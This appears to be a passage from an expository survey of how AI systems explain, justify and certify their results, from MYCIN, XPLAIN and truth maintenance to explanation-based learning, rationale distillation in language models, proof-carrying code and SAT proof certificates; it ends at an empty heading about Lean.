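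Clancey says that the certainty factors in MYCIN's causal rules generally combined how likely a diagnosis was with how important it was to consider it when choosing treatment. MYCIN's record gave no way to separate the two, so a physician could easily read 0.4 as a probability when it partly reflected how dangerous it would be to miss the disease.

Clancey reports that physicians very often could not say why a rule they followed was correct, or gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they clearly did not think of them in ordinary practice. The developers had therefore not simply neglected to write down what the experts told them. Some reasons that help students are also false. Medical students learned to associate low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria "eating" the glucose. Research had discredited this account, but it was still a useful aid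 to memory. A system that stored it as the justification would have given students a plausible but false explanation of a sound rule.

### NEOMYCIN's explicit strategy

Clancey and his colleagues reorganized MYCIN's knowledge into a new program, NEOMYCIN, in which they wrote the strategy as separate rules. Davis had already experimented with meta-rules, which are rules about how to use other rules. Under one of them, MYCIN was to try rules mentioning Enterobacteriaceae before rules mentioning another group of bacteria when the patient had a pelvic abscess. This order follows the general principle of considering common causes first, but the meta-rule did not include that principle. A student could therefore have learned the order for pelvic abscesses without learning how to approach meningitis.

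NEOMYCIN expressed the general idea as a separate rule that named no bacteria. Under one rule, the program pursued the common causes of the disease under consideration, and under a later one it pursued any unusual causes. The developers stored the medical knowledge separately, with each disease's causes labelled as common or unusual. When the program was considering bacterial meningitis and reached the rule about unusual causes, it looked up the label, found groups such as the gram-negative rods and pursued them in turn. A low white cell count is relevant to these groups, but NEOMYCIN first asked the broader question of whether the patient was a compromised host, as a physician would. The same strategy rule could work for any disease whose causes were labelled.

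With the strategy in this form, a program can explain why it asks a question by citing the stage the diagnosis has reached. But translating the rule into English is no longer enough, because someone who wants to know why the program has just asked about her immune system isn't helped by being told that it pursues unusual causes if there are any. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* notes that Diane Warner Hasling, working with Clancey, developed WHY and HOW facilities for NEOMYCIN, and that how to connect general strategies with the case at hand was still an open question.

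Clancey says the reorganization required many hours with the people who originally wrote the rules to work out what each rule and condition was for. He had written in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1981) that other people found MYCIN's rules difficult to modify, so the missing knowledge also made maintenance difficult. NEOMYCIN still left some knowledge implicit. The order of its strategy rules made the program compare diseases at the same level before going into more detail, and no rule recorded the reason.

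In 1993, Clancey still thought the division into strategy, structure and support was sound, but he had become more cautious about making everything explicit. For example, developers might take a strategy rule for asking general questions before specific ones and replace it with the exact conditions under which this is sensible, such as being in a hurry and looking for a rare finding. The program would then need information about how rare each finding is and whether the user is in a hurry. It would also fail to apply the rule in situations that the developers did not think of.

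### XPLAIN and the digitalis adviser

While Clancey analyzed an existing program to find the reasons behind it, William Swartout at MIT tried to record the reasons as a new one was being built. He worked on a program that gave advice on digitalis, a drug that strengthens and steadies the heartbeat. The toxic dose of digitalis is only a little higher than the useful one, and some patients are unusually sensitive to it.

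An earlier version of the adviser produced explanations by translating its code and its trace into English. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, gives an example for a patient with myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid. The explanation included adding myxedema to one list of conditions, removing it from another, setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.67 and adding myxedema to the reasons for the reduction. Most of this was bookkeeping, and the explanation never stated plainly that the program was going to reduce the dose. It had fidelity because the program had taken every step it described, but physicians would have found it confusing.

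It also could not explain why the dose should be lower. In the spring of 1979 Swartout had medical students and more senior trainees use the program and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself. One asked why the program recommended a temporary reduction. He explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The programmers had used such knowledge when writing the program but had not recorded it in the code. Swartout compares this to baking a cake successfully without knowing why the recipe calls for baking powder.

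Another approach is to write the explanations in advance and attach them to parts of the program. Swartout objected that programmers have to anticipate every question, and that they can change the code and forget to change the text. His solution, which *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) describes in full, was to have an automatic programmer, called the Writer, write the adviser and record its decisions. The Writer worked from two bodies of knowledge.

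The "domain model" contained facts about the heart and the drug, but no instructions. For example, too much calcium in the blood, too little potassium, and digitalis all increase the heart's "automaticity", the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. Increased automaticity can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat.

The "domain principles" contained general methods. The one for anticipating a drug's toxic effects had three parts:

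- **Goal:** anticipate toxicity from the drug.
- **Rationale:** look for any finding that can cause a dangerous change which the drug can also cause.
- **Method:** if the patient has the finding, reduce the dose, and otherwise maintain it.

The principle mentions neither digitalis nor calcium, so the Writer could have used it for other drugs with a different domain model.

The Writer produced the adviser by breaking the goal of administering digitalis into smaller goals. For the goal of anticipating toxicity, it compared the rationale with the domain model and found two matches, high calcium and low potassium. It then made a copy of the method for each, so that one reduced the dose when calcium was high and the other when potassium was low.

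This left open what to do for a patient with both findings. The right answer could be one reduction or two, depending on the medical facts. The Writer had a further principle that applied the reductions one after the other if three conditions held. Neither finding could be a cause of the other, since the program would then count the same problem twice. The two effects also had to add up, so that having both was worse than having one. Finally, each reduction had to multiply the dose by a number below one, because repeated subtraction could produce a negative dose. In one of Swartout's examples, the program adjusts for high calcium by multiplying a dose of 0.25 by 0.8, giving 0.20. The Writer continued in this way until it reached simple operations such as multiplication.

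The Writer saved the whole tree of goals, which Swartout called the "refinement structure", along with the principles it had used and the facts they had matched. This tree recorded how the adviser was written, whereas MYCIN's history tree recorded how MYCIN handled one patient. The Writer finished before any physician used the adviser.

When the system asked for a patient's potassium level and the physician typed "why?", XPLAIN built its answer from this record. The first sentence, that the system was anticipating digitalis toxicity, came from the goal above the current step. The next part came from the rationale, with the matching facts filled in. It explained that low potassium increases automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation, and that digitalis increases automaticity too. The last part, that the system therefore reduces the dose if it finds low potassium, came from the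 method. If the physician then asked "why?" about calcium, XPLAIN gave a shorter answer and pointed out the similarity to potassium.

XPLAIN could also explain the principle itself, which was to look for findings that cause a dangerous change digitalis also causes, and to reduce the dose for each. The earlier adviser could list the sensitivities it checked or describe the code for each check, but it could not explain what made something a sensitivity. To keep bookkeeping steps out of the explanations, the developer marked them in the general method, and the marks carried over to every copy the Writer made of it.

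Building the adviser this way exposed a medical error. The original program had treated myxedema as increasing sensitivity to digitalis, as high calcium does, but myxedema failed the requirement that the effects add up. Swartout went back to the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the kidneys' removal of the drug, so it accumulates, rather than making the patient more sensitive to it. Myxedema therefore belongs in the part of the program that calculates how fast the drug leaves the body. The old trace could have shown the 0.67 reduction for years without anyone noticing that the reason for it was wrong.

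This is good evidence that writing down justifications can improve a program, though it is a single case. XPLAIN could not have caught every error. If the domain model had wrongly stated that some harmless finding increased automaticity, the Writer would have added an unnecessary reduction and XPLAIN would have given a coherent justification for it. Swartout's comparison of sample explanations shows that XPLAIN could answer more questions than the old adviser, but not that physicians made better decisions with the answers.

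The system re-created major portions of the old adviser but not, for example, the part that judged whether the patient was improving. It also could not explain the conditions for combining reductions, although Swartout acknowledged that whether two effects add up is a medical question that physicians might well ask about. He suggested that the Writer keep old versions of the adviser instead of throwing them away. If a new version made a smaller reduction than a physician remembered for a similar patient, the system could then explain what had changed and why.

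Swartout at first planned to write the record of the program's development by hand, because having an automatic programmer write the adviser seemed like a lot of trouble to go to for an explanation. He changed his mind because most of the work was in representing the medical knowledge, and generating the program after that was not much harder. He suspected that this was true in general, and that there was no easier way to get explanations based on an understanding of the program. However, digitalis therapy is a narrow subject, and he had an existing program to copy.

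### Explainable Expert Systems and the cost of the knowledge

The Explainable Expert Systems (EES) project at the University of Southern California extended this approach. In *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems* (1985), Neches, Swartout and Moore argued that developers should record the unstated knowledge behind a system's design, both to explain the system and to make it easier to maintain. Paris's *Explainable Expert Systems*, the project's final report, lists DARPA as the sponsor. DARPA later ran the XAI programme.

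The framework recorded more than XPLAIN had. *Explanations in knowledge systems* (Swartout, Paris and Moore, 1991) lists justifications of the system's actions, explanations of its general problem-solving strategies and descriptions of its terminology. The first two correspond to what Clancey had found missing from MYCIN. The descriptions of terminology help with a problem that came up in Swartout's 1979 trial and that XPLAIN did not address. The old adviser had asked whether the patient's kidney function was stable, and the user did not know how to answer because it was abnormal but not changing. A trace would not have helped, because the user needed to know what "stable" meant in the question.

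*A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* (Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues, 1998) reports that developers of expert systems had been neither quick nor eager to adopt frameworks such as EES. It suggests that developers found it a burden to write down abstract knowledge that the system did not seem to need for its main job, and that the same person is unlikely to be an expert both in a subject and in communicating it. It gives no figures for the extra work. To show how little attention explanation received in practice, it cites a popular textbook on expert systems that stresses the importance of explanation twice in the introduction and then does not discuss it again in 600 pages.

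Other researchers left the expert system unchanged and built a separate explanation after it had finished running. This spared the system's developers extra work, but Barzilay and colleagues object that building the explanation this way requires reasoning very similar to what the system has already done. XPLAIN did not need to reason again because it read its justifications from the record the Writer had saved.

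### Choosing what to record

A designer can keep a trace, make the system's strategy explicit, or record the justification for its rules. For the bank's loan system, each would answer different questions.

| Record | A question it can answer | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | Which rule refused the loan, and on what facts? | Writing rules in a fixed format and saving every step |
| Strategy | Why does the system ask about salary before other debts? | Separating the order of work from the rules, and classifying the knowledge it applies to |
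| Justification | Why is the limit 1500? | Finding out and recording the facts and principles behind the rule |

A trace takes so little effort to record that there is rarely a good reason to omit it, and the bank's auditing program may need nothing else. Strategy matters most to someone who has to learn the job or follow a long series of questions. A new loan officer might learn from the order in which the system asks about an applicant's finances, but only if somebody chose that order for a reason. Justifications are for people who doubt a rule, have to change it or need to know when to make an exception, and programs can use them too.

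A designer does not have to record justifications for everything. Clancey points out that some of MYCIN's rules were definitions or everyday facts, such as that a male patient is not pregnant, and that saying so is enough to explain them. The causal rules needed most of the work. Swartout's system also allowed developers to write parts of a program by hand and explain those parts by translating the code, as before. The bank could therefore concentrate on the rules that applicants are likely to dispute. It might record in detail why the limit is 1500, including who set it and what losses they expected at a lower figure, but record no justification for the rule that an application must have a date.

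## Writing explanations that programs use to find faults and learn

The bank could also give the justification for its 1500 limit to the loan program itself. Suppose the program refuses a run of applicants who then borrow elsewhere and repay their loans. A person would use what she knows about wages and prices to look for the estimate most likely to be wrong. A program can make the same search only if the justification lists every belief the limit depends on, in a form the program can trace backwards step by step. The list can be long, since a program can easily process sixty beliefs.

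### Tracing a contradiction to an assumption

Programs were already using such records in the 1970s to keep their own beliefs consistent. The best-known early example is Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system of 1979. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) explains that in such systems a problem solver draws conclusions, and the truth maintenance system stores each one with the beliefs that support it. Despite its name, the truth maintenance system cannot tell whether beliefs are true. It marks each belief "in" if the program currently holds it and "out" if it does not. Marking a belief "out" does not mean that the program holds the opposite belief.

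The stored supports become important when two beliefs conflict. De Kleer shows this with four formulas, which are easier to follow in terms of the bank:

- If the payroll record is up to date, the applicant earns 1200.
- If her employer's letter is accurate, she earns 1500.
- If both documents are good, the file needs no further checking.
- She cannot earn both 1200 and 1500.

The program assumes that each document is good unless it has evidence to the contrary, so it concludes both that she earns 1200 and that she earns 1500. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. A system like Doyle's avoids this by tracing the supports back to the two assumptions and giving up one of them, say that the letter is good. The 1500 and the conclusion that the file needs no checking then go out, but the 1200 stays in. To see what would follow from the letter instead, the program has to change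 the markings, because it can hold only one consistent set of beliefs at a time.

De Kleer's system keeps both possibilities. It labels each belief with the sets of assumptions under which the belief holds, and it records any set that leads to a contradiction as a "nogood".

| Belief | Label before the contradiction | Label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| She earns 1200 | record | record |
| She earns 1500 | letter | letter |
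| The file needs no further checking | record and letter together | none |

Only the third belief loses its support. The program can keep reasoning about either salary. To find out what holds if the letter is right, it looks for beliefs whose labels require nothing else.

These records also save work. De Kleer gives a deliberately artificial puzzle with three unknowns, *x*, *y* and *z*, each either 0 or 1. The program must run a very long calculation on each, and the result for *y* must differ from the other two. Trying all eight combinations in full takes 24 calculations. A program that returns to its most recent choice whenever it fails needs 14, and de Kleer points out that eight of those are easy to avoid. For example, if *x* and *y* are both 0, their results are equal and the attempt fails whatever *z* is, but the program changes *z* and fails again. A record of what each result depended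 on would show that *z* played no part, so the program could change *y* instead. However, de Kleer notes that even the most sophisticated truth maintenance system finds only the solutions that plain enumeration would find.

His earlier program LOCAL used the same idea to find faults in electronic circuits. It assumed that each component was working and predicted how the circuit should behave. When predictions and measurements conflicted, at least one of the components used to derive the conflicting values had to be faulty. The program had to track exactly which assumptions each prediction depended on, and it had to keep contradictory predictions side by side to choose the most informative measurement to make next.

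### A geological rule and its 65 supporting beliefs

A truth maintenance system can identify which assumptions clash, but not which of them is wrong or how. Smith, Mitchell and colleagues (1985) added some of this information in *Representation and Use of Explicit Justifications for Knowledge Base Refinement*, because they wanted an expert system to work out why one of its own rules had failed. Their justifications let the system generate explanations "for its own use", whereas Swartout's XPLAIN had used justifications to answer physicians.

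The test case was the Dipmeter Advisor, a program that inferred underground rock structures from the tilt of the layers along a borehole. One of its rules, NFR12, identified late faults, which are fractures along which the rock slipped after it had been compacted. Compacted rock is not very plastic, so the slip distorts only a thin region just above the fracture. This region appears in the tilt readings as what geologists call a "red pattern". If the program had already found a normal fault (a broader class that includes late faults) and there was a red pattern less than 50 feet long above it, the rule classified the fault as late.

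The 50 feet comes from two estimates. For late faults on the US Gulf Coast, the rule's justification puts the distorted region at less than 13 feet thick and its tilt at less than 75 degrees. A borehole crosses a tilted layer at a slant, so it passes through more rock than the layer's thickness:

length along the borehole = thickness ÷ cos(tilt) = 13 ÷ cos 75° = 13 ÷ 0.259 ≈ 50 feet

A trace would show only that the program compared a red pattern with 50 feet and found it too long. The justification also contains the reasoning behind the 50-foot limit. Smith and colleagues gave every belief in it a type: true by definition, derived from geological theory, based on statistics, or a default that the program uses because the real value is usually unavailable. Each link between beliefs also records which kinds of error can pass along it, such as a condition that is too narrow or too broad, or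 a number that is too high or too low.

Suppose a geologist tells the program that it should have called a certain normal fault a late fault. The component that looks for faults in the program's knowledge, called the Critic, finds from the trace that NFR12 could have drawn this conclusion but did not, because the red pattern was longer than 50 feet. The rule's condition was therefore too narrow. The Critic then works backwards:

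1. The rule reverses a geological claim, that late faults produce red patterns shorter than 50 feet. If the rule is too narrow, this claim must be too narrow as well.
2. The claim depends partly on definitions, such as that the pattern from a distorted region is called red and that every late fault is a normal fault. The Critic rules these out.
3. It also depends on the distortion lying above the fault, which is a matter of theory. The Critic sets this aside and will return to it only if nothing else explains the failure.
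4. That leaves the claim about length, which five beliefs support directly. Three of them are assumptions that no part of the pattern is missing because the borehole caved in, the instrument malfunctioned or the layering was not preserved. An error in any of these would make the pattern shorter than expected. This one was longer, so the Critic rules out all three.
5. One of the remaining two is the claim that the borehole passes through less than 50 feet of distorted rock. This leads back through the formula to the two estimates. Either 13 feet or 75 degrees is too low.

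The fourth step is the main advance over truth maintenance. A system that recorded only which beliefs supported which would still have listed the caved-in borehole as a possible fault.

The Critic cannot choose between the two estimates from the justification alone. For example, a pattern of about 62 feet could come from a region 16 feet thick tilted at 75 degrees or from one 13 feet thick tilted at 78, so the Critic looks for other measurements from the same borehole. Even when it has identified which estimate failed, changing the rule may be a mistake. A single unusually steep fault is a reason to update the statistics, and to raise the limit if many more follow. Smith and colleagues planned to leave this decision to the user, who would see the Critic's analysis in a rule editor.

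The Critic can trace an error only to beliefs that appear in the justification, so if an author left one out to make the text easier to read, the Critic could never find an error in it. The Critic would also miss an error in a belief wrongly labelled as true by definition, because it rules out such beliefs without examining them. In the published justification, one belief with this label turns a thickness of less than 13 feet into less than 10. This is presumably a misprint, but the Critic would have missed it if it had been in the program. The builders also dropped the restriction to the Gulf Coast from the rule, because it rarely made a difference and ignoring it was not disastrous, but they kept it in the justification. If the rule fails in another region, the Critic can then trace the failure to estimates that are specific to the Gulf Coast.

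The justification for this one rule contains some 65 supporting beliefs, which the researchers wrote by hand. They feared that asking specialists for many more justifications would be a serious burden, and they had built a prototype that derived rules and justifications together from an approximate theory. They demonstrate the Critic's reasoning on a single example and give no figures for how often it finds the real cause. They acknowledge that many of the program's rules are "convenient falsehoods". A strictly correct NFR12 would have to require a fault angle below 75 degrees, but geologists typically don't know the angle, so they could hardly ever use such a rule. A full justification of the existing rule would have to explain why it is useful as well as why it is roughly true.

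### Learning a rule from the proof of one example

Tom Mitchell, one of the designers of the Critic, also worked on programs that construct an explanation and then learn a rule from it. *Explanation-Based Generalization* (1986), which he wrote with Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, sets out the method, and DeJong and Mooney published a related one the same year. The program receives an example of a concept, uses what it already knows to prove that the example fits the concept, and then generalizes the proof into a rule.

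Mitchell and his colleagues' best-known example concerns whether one object is safe to stack on another. The program is given the rules that stacking is safe if the upper object is lighter, that weight is volume times density, and that an end table can be assumed to weigh 5 units. Its example is a red box with a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1, on a blue end table. The program proves that this is safe by calculating that the box weighs 0.1, which is less than the table's 5. It then replaces the box and table with variables and keeps only the conditions that the proof used, so it drops the colours. The resulting rule is that any object whose volume times density is less than 5 is safe to stack on any end table.

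A program that learned by comparing examples would need to see boxes and tables of several colours before it could discard colour as irrelevant. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1989), in *Explanation-Based Learning*, call the explanation-based approach "analytical and knowledge-intensive" and comparing examples "empirical and knowledge-poor". But the explanation-based method requires a complete and correct theory of the domain, as Zito-Wolf (1991) points out in *Book Review*, a review of Steven Minton's book on the subject. If the theory wrongly listed the weight of end tables as 50, the program would prove a dangerous rule just as easily.

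The program also learns nothing that its theory did not already imply. It could have proved the next box safe without the new rule, which only makes the proof faster. The course slides *Explanation-Based Learning* describe this as learning to solve problems faster, not learning to solve problems that were previously insoluble, but raise the question of whether the distinction holds when time is limited. A program that has to answer within a minute may well solve more problems if it works twice as fast.

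A rule learned from one proof can also be too narrow. Etzioni and Minton explain in *Why EBL Produces Overly-Specific Knowledge* that the method finds the most general conditions under which that proof works, but the conclusion may be true more generally. The stacking rule covers end tables because its proof used the weight of an end table, so it does not apply to the same box on a heavy desk, which is just as safe.

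The program must also decide how far to break the proof down. It could stop at "the object weighs less than 5", which is more useful when somebody has weighed the object but not measured it. Mitchell and his colleagues' method breaks everything down into basic terms, while DeJong and Mooney suggested doing so only where the proof as a whole needs it. Zito-Wolf sees little evidence that breaking everything down is best. The MYCIN researchers similarly had to decide how much detail to show a physician, but here the wrong level of detail makes the rule apply too rarely or take too long to check.

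### When learned rules slow a program down

A program has to check whether a learned rule applies before it can use it, and this takes time even when the answer is no. With enough rules, the checking can take longer than the work the rules save. Minton called this the utility problem. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*, state the condition for rules that guide a program's choices: the cumulative benefits of applying them must outweigh the cumulative costs of testing whether they apply. The course slides give Minton's measure for a single rule:

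utility = (average saving × how often the rule applies when tested) − average cost of testing it

Suppose a rule saves 200 milliseconds when it applies, but applies in only one of every 20 tests, and each test takes 15 milliseconds. The average saving is 10 milliseconds per test, so even a correct rule would slow the program by an average of 5 milliseconds each time it is tested. According to the slides, rules that almost apply waste the most time, because the program can reject obviously irrelevant ones sooner.

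Minton worked on this problem in PRODIGY, a planning program that repeatedly chose which goal to pursue and which action to try. PRODIGY selected instructive decisions from the trace of a solved problem, then proved why a choice had succeeded, failed, undone something already achieved, or been the only one that worked. It turned each proof into a rule for future choices and shortened the rule to make it quicker to check. It then monitored the rule in use and discarded it if checking it took more time than it was estimated to save. Zito-Wolf reports that PRODIGY typically kept only about 20 per cent of its rules, even though it had derived each one by proof.

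With the rules it kept, PRODIGY was consistently two to three times as fast. Minton tested it on several hundred problems in stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling jobs in a workshop, and the learned rules did nearly as well as rules written by hand. Both the shortening and the discarding were critical. However, Zito-Wolf points out that the monitoring could go wrong, because many poor rules could reduce the savings the program credited to a good one. He also expected the advantage to grow exponentially with problem size, since a good rule cuts down the options at every step, but the published results did not clearly show this.

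Most of PRODIGY's useful rules came from failures and from goals that interfered with one another, not from successes. Zito-Wolf notes that PRODIGY was more restricted in the successes it could learn from, so this result may not show that programs learn more from explaining their mistakes. He also cites Oren Etzioni's finding that explanations of success tended to be recursive. To explain how to clear a block at the bottom of a pile, for example, a program has to explain how to clear the block above it, and so on up the pile. Such explanations are difficult to turn into efficient rules.

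Etzioni (1990), in *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works*, used this theory to predict that a program called STATIC could sometimes do as well as PRODIGY. STATIC worked out its rules by analysing the description of a domain, without solving any training problems. It matched PRODIGY's learning in all of Minton's problem domains. Learning in those domains therefore did not require a program to explain its own experience, although examples could still help by showing which of many possible rules would come up in practice.

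Zito-Wolf objects more broadly that the method treats an explanation as a proof. People also learn from rules of thumb and often have to act on incomplete or inconsistent knowledge. For most photographs, conversations or medical scans, nobody has a theory that a program could use to prove the right answer.

### Explanations as training data for neural networks

A neural network doesn't need such a theory, because it learns from large numbers of examples. But this means it can easily learn the wrong thing. If every safely stacked box in its training data were red, it might rely on the colour. An explanation can help by showing the network which features of an example are relevant.

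Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez did this with feature attributions in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017). For each training example, somebody marks the inputs that should not affect the answer. During training, the method calculates how much a small change in each input would alter the network's output, squares this figure for the marked inputs and adds the total to the network's error:

total error = prediction error + λ × (sum of squared sensitivities to the marked inputs)

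The number λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The network can now reduce its total error only by depending less on the marked inputs. In one experiment, the researchers added a grey square to a corner of each image of a handwritten digit. In the training images the shade of the square depended on the digit, and in the test images it was random. An ordinary network learned to use the shade and did badly on the test. A network trained with the corners marked as irrelevant did almost as well as one trained on images without the squares.

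Training a network to ignore irrelevant inputs requires somebody to know in advance which inputs are irrelevant. Where nobody had marked the data, Ross and his colleagues trained one network, penalized a second for using the inputs the first had relied on, and continued in this way to get a set of networks that reached their answers differently, from which a person could choose. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* also found that training a network on its own attributions may improve their plausibility more reliably than their fidelity. A developer therefore has to test such a network on cases where the shortcut fails, as Ross and his colleagues did, as well as inspect its new attributions.

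In *Evaluating Explanations* (2022), Pruthi and colleagues used training to measure how good an explanation is. They trained "student" models to predict the answers of a "teacher" model. Some students trained on only the texts and the teacher's answers, while others also received the words that an attribution method had scored as important. The researchers measured the value of the explanations by how much they improved the students' accuracy on new texts.

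The students did not receive explanations for the new texts, because an attribution method could otherwise score well by encoding the answer in the explanation, for instance by highlighting the first word whenever the teacher's verdict was positive. The researchers compared several attribution methods on text classification and question answering and found differences between them that were moderately to highly consistent across kinds of student. This approach is close to Dhurandhar and colleagues' definition of interpretability, which is also based on the recipient's performance. Explanations that help these students might not help a person, who learns from far fewer examples.

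Language models can also learn from rationales in ordinary prose. In *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023), Hsieh and colleagues prompted PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to give reasons as well as answers. They then trained much smaller T5 models to predict the answer or write the rationale, depending on a label at the start of each input. In use, the small models could answer without writing a rationale, so the extra training did not slow them down.

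On a difficult test of whether one statement follows from another, a T5 model with 770 million parameters did better than PaLM after training with rationales on 80 per cent of the available examples. The same model trained only on answers struggled to match PaLM even with all the examples. On an easier test of the same kind, training with rationales on an eighth of the examples beat training only on answers with the full set. The results show that the rationales added something useful to the answers, but not what it was. The small models might have learned the reasons, or benefited from practice in writing out intermediate steps of any kind.

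### Whether a rationale has to be correct or readable

In 2025, researchers tried to separate these possibilities by damaging the rationales. Li, Cao and colleagues, in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained a model with 32 billion parameters on 17,000 long worked solutions. Its accuracy was only 3.2 per cent lower when the solutions had wrong answers than when they had correct ones. Shuffling or deleting the steps lowered accuracy much more. They concluded that the structure of a long solution matters more than the content of its steps. But a solution with a wrong answer may still contain dozens of sound steps and one slip, so the small drop in accuracy does not show that a model can learn equally well from nonsense.

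In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues trained models from scratch to find paths through mazes, using traces from a standard search algorithm so that a program could check every step. Models trained on entirely correct traces still often wrote invalid traces before giving correct paths. The researchers also trained models on traces that had nothing to do with the mazes they accompanied. These models did about as well as the others, and sometimes better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. This is strong evidence that, at least for small models on a formal task, a trace can improve the answers without being a correct account of how to reach them. It is less clear how far the result applies to a large language model that has already learned what most of the words in a rationale mean.

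Readability seems to be no more necessary than correctness. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati trained models on four kinds of text: DeepSeek R1's reasoning traces, summaries of those traces, explanations written afterwards, and step-by-step solutions generated by an algorithm that guaranteed they were correct. They also asked 100 people to rate how interpretable each kind was. Training on the original R1 traces gave the best performance, but people rated those traces the least interpretable.

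A program that uses a trace to handle the case in hand, like the small models that Roytburg and colleagues tested, depends more on what that one trace contains than a program that trains on thousands of them. The Critic depended entirely on its record. If Smith and colleagues had given it the justification for a different rule, it would have followed the links in the same way and traced the fault to a belief that had nothing to do with the 50 feet.

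## Writing proofs that programs can check

The Critic had to rely on the people who wrote its justifications, just as a truth maintenance system has to rely on the program that passes it conclusions. A program that receives a result from an unknown source needs a stricter kind of explanation, called a certificate. A certificate is a formal record, such as a proof, that lets the program check that the result is correct without relying on its source.

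### Proof-carrying code

The computer scientist George Necula applied this idea to software in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). He proposed that when a computer, the host, has to run code from an unknown supplier, the supplier should send a proof that the code obeys the host's rules. The alternatives he considered were monitoring the code as it runs, which slows it down, and requiring a digital signature, which identifies the supplier but doesn't show that the code is safe.

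He and Peter Lee had tested the method a year earlier on packet filters, which are small programs that run inside an operating system and pick out the network packets an application wants. A faulty filter could read or overwrite memory belonging to other programs. In simplified form, the method works like this:

1. The host publishes a safety policy. Suppose it allows a filter to read only the packet it is examining, and guarantees that every packet has at least 64 bytes.
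2. A program goes through the filter's instructions and produces a formula that is true only if all of them obey the policy. An instruction that reads the byte at position 12 adds the condition that 12 is less than the packet's length.
3. The supplier proves the formula and sends the proof with the filter. Here the proof is short, because 12 is less than 64 and the length is at least 64.
4. The host produces the formula again from the code it has received. A small checker then confirms that each step of the proof follows the rules of logic and that the proof ends with this formula.

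The supplier does the hard work of finding the proof. In the tests with packet filters, the host needed only 1 to 3 milliseconds to check a proof, and the filter then ran without further monitoring. If somebody alters the filter on the way to the host so that it reads position 1,200, the host's formula changes and the old proof no longer matches it. If an altered filter does pass the check, it is safe to run.

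A program that passes the check may still be useless. A filter that discards every packet would pass, because it never reads forbidden memory. The check is also only as good as the host's policy and the program that produces the formula. In *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (2001), Andrew Appel pointed out that in one commercial system this program had 23,000 lines of code, and an error in it could let unsafe code through however small the checker was.

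### How a solver proves that there is no solution

A satisfiability solver takes a set of conditions on yes-or-no variables and looks for values that meet them all. If it finds some, anyone can check them by substituting them into the conditions. If it reports that none exist, the user needs further evidence, because solvers are complicated programs and can have bugs.

Suppose the bank has four rules about who reviews a loan file:

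1. The auditor or the manager must review it.
2. If the manager reviews it, the auditor must too.
3. If the auditor reviews it, the manager must too.
4. They must not both review it.

No arrangement satisfies all four rules. A solver can prove this in two lines, "the auditor reviews the file" and "contradiction". The checker tests the first line by assuming the opposite and following only the consequences that the rules force. If the auditor does not review the file, rule 1 requires the manager to review it, and rule 2 then requires the auditor to review it too, which contradicts the assumption. The checker therefore accepts the line and adds it to the rules. Since the auditor must now review the file, rule 3 requires the manager to review it and rule 4 forbids him to, so the second line is also correct.

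The checker is simple because it never has to guess. The solver can leave out its failed attempts and the forced consequences, which the checker works out again. DRAT, a widely used format for these proofs, lets the solver mark lines it no longer needs, which saves the checker time. It also allows some steps that don't follow from the conditions, as long as they cannot make a solvable problem unsolvable.

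### The 200-terabyte proof

A person can follow a two-line proof and see which rules to change. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek produced a very different proof in 2016. It answered an old question about Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 where the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third. Can every positive whole number be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour?

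It is possible for the numbers up to 7,824, where the certificate is a list of colours, but impossible for the numbers up to 7,825. To prove the impossibility, the researchers divided the problem into about a million cases and ran solvers on 800 processor cores for about two days. The resulting DRAT proof took up almost 200 terabytes. They also published a 68-gigabyte version from which others can reconstruct the full proof, though doing so means repeating much of the computation.

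Some steps needed a separate argument. For example, the researchers fixed the colour of 2,520, which appears in more of the triples than any other number. This was harmless because swapping red and blue throughout a valid colouring gives another valid one. Luís Cruz-Filipe and colleagues later used the proof assistant Coq to verify that such shortcuts were sound and that the solver's formula represented the question about triples.

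The explanation is complete and has perfect fidelity, yet a mathematician who wants to know what is special about 7,825 learns almost nothing from it. She could ask how the solver justified any line, as a physician could with MYCIN's HOW command. But each answer would cover only a few numbers and their colours, and there are far too many lines for the answers to add up to a reason. In *The Science of Brute Force* (2017), Heule and Kullmann called short true statements "alien" if they have only very long proofs.

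### One proof for several readers

Deborah McGuinness and Paulo Pinheiro da Silva tried to make a single proof useful to both programs and people. Their system, the Inference Web, described in *Explaining Answers from the Semantic Web* (2004), explained answers that programs put together from several sources on the web. Each reasoning program recorded its steps in its own way, so another program could not easily check or reuse them.

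The Inference Web gave reasoning programs a common format for proofs. Each step contained its conclusion, the rule that produced it and links to the steps it depended on. A shared registry described the rules, the reasoning programs and the original sources. If the bank used the Inference Web, a credit agency's program could send a proof of how much the applicant owed, and the loan program could include that proof in its own. An auditing program could compare each step with the registered rule.

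For people, the Inference Web offered a browser and a way to replace several detailed steps with one simpler step. The loan officer could read that the applicant's debts were too high, then open the details if he doubted the figure. Swartout's XPLAIN hid bookkeeping in a similar way, but the steps in the Inference Web could come from programs that different people had written. Somebody still had to register the rules and decide which steps to combine. A portable proof also depends on the facts it starts from. If the credit agency has recorded the wrong debt, the conclusion can be wrong even when every later step is valid.

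### What Lean can settle

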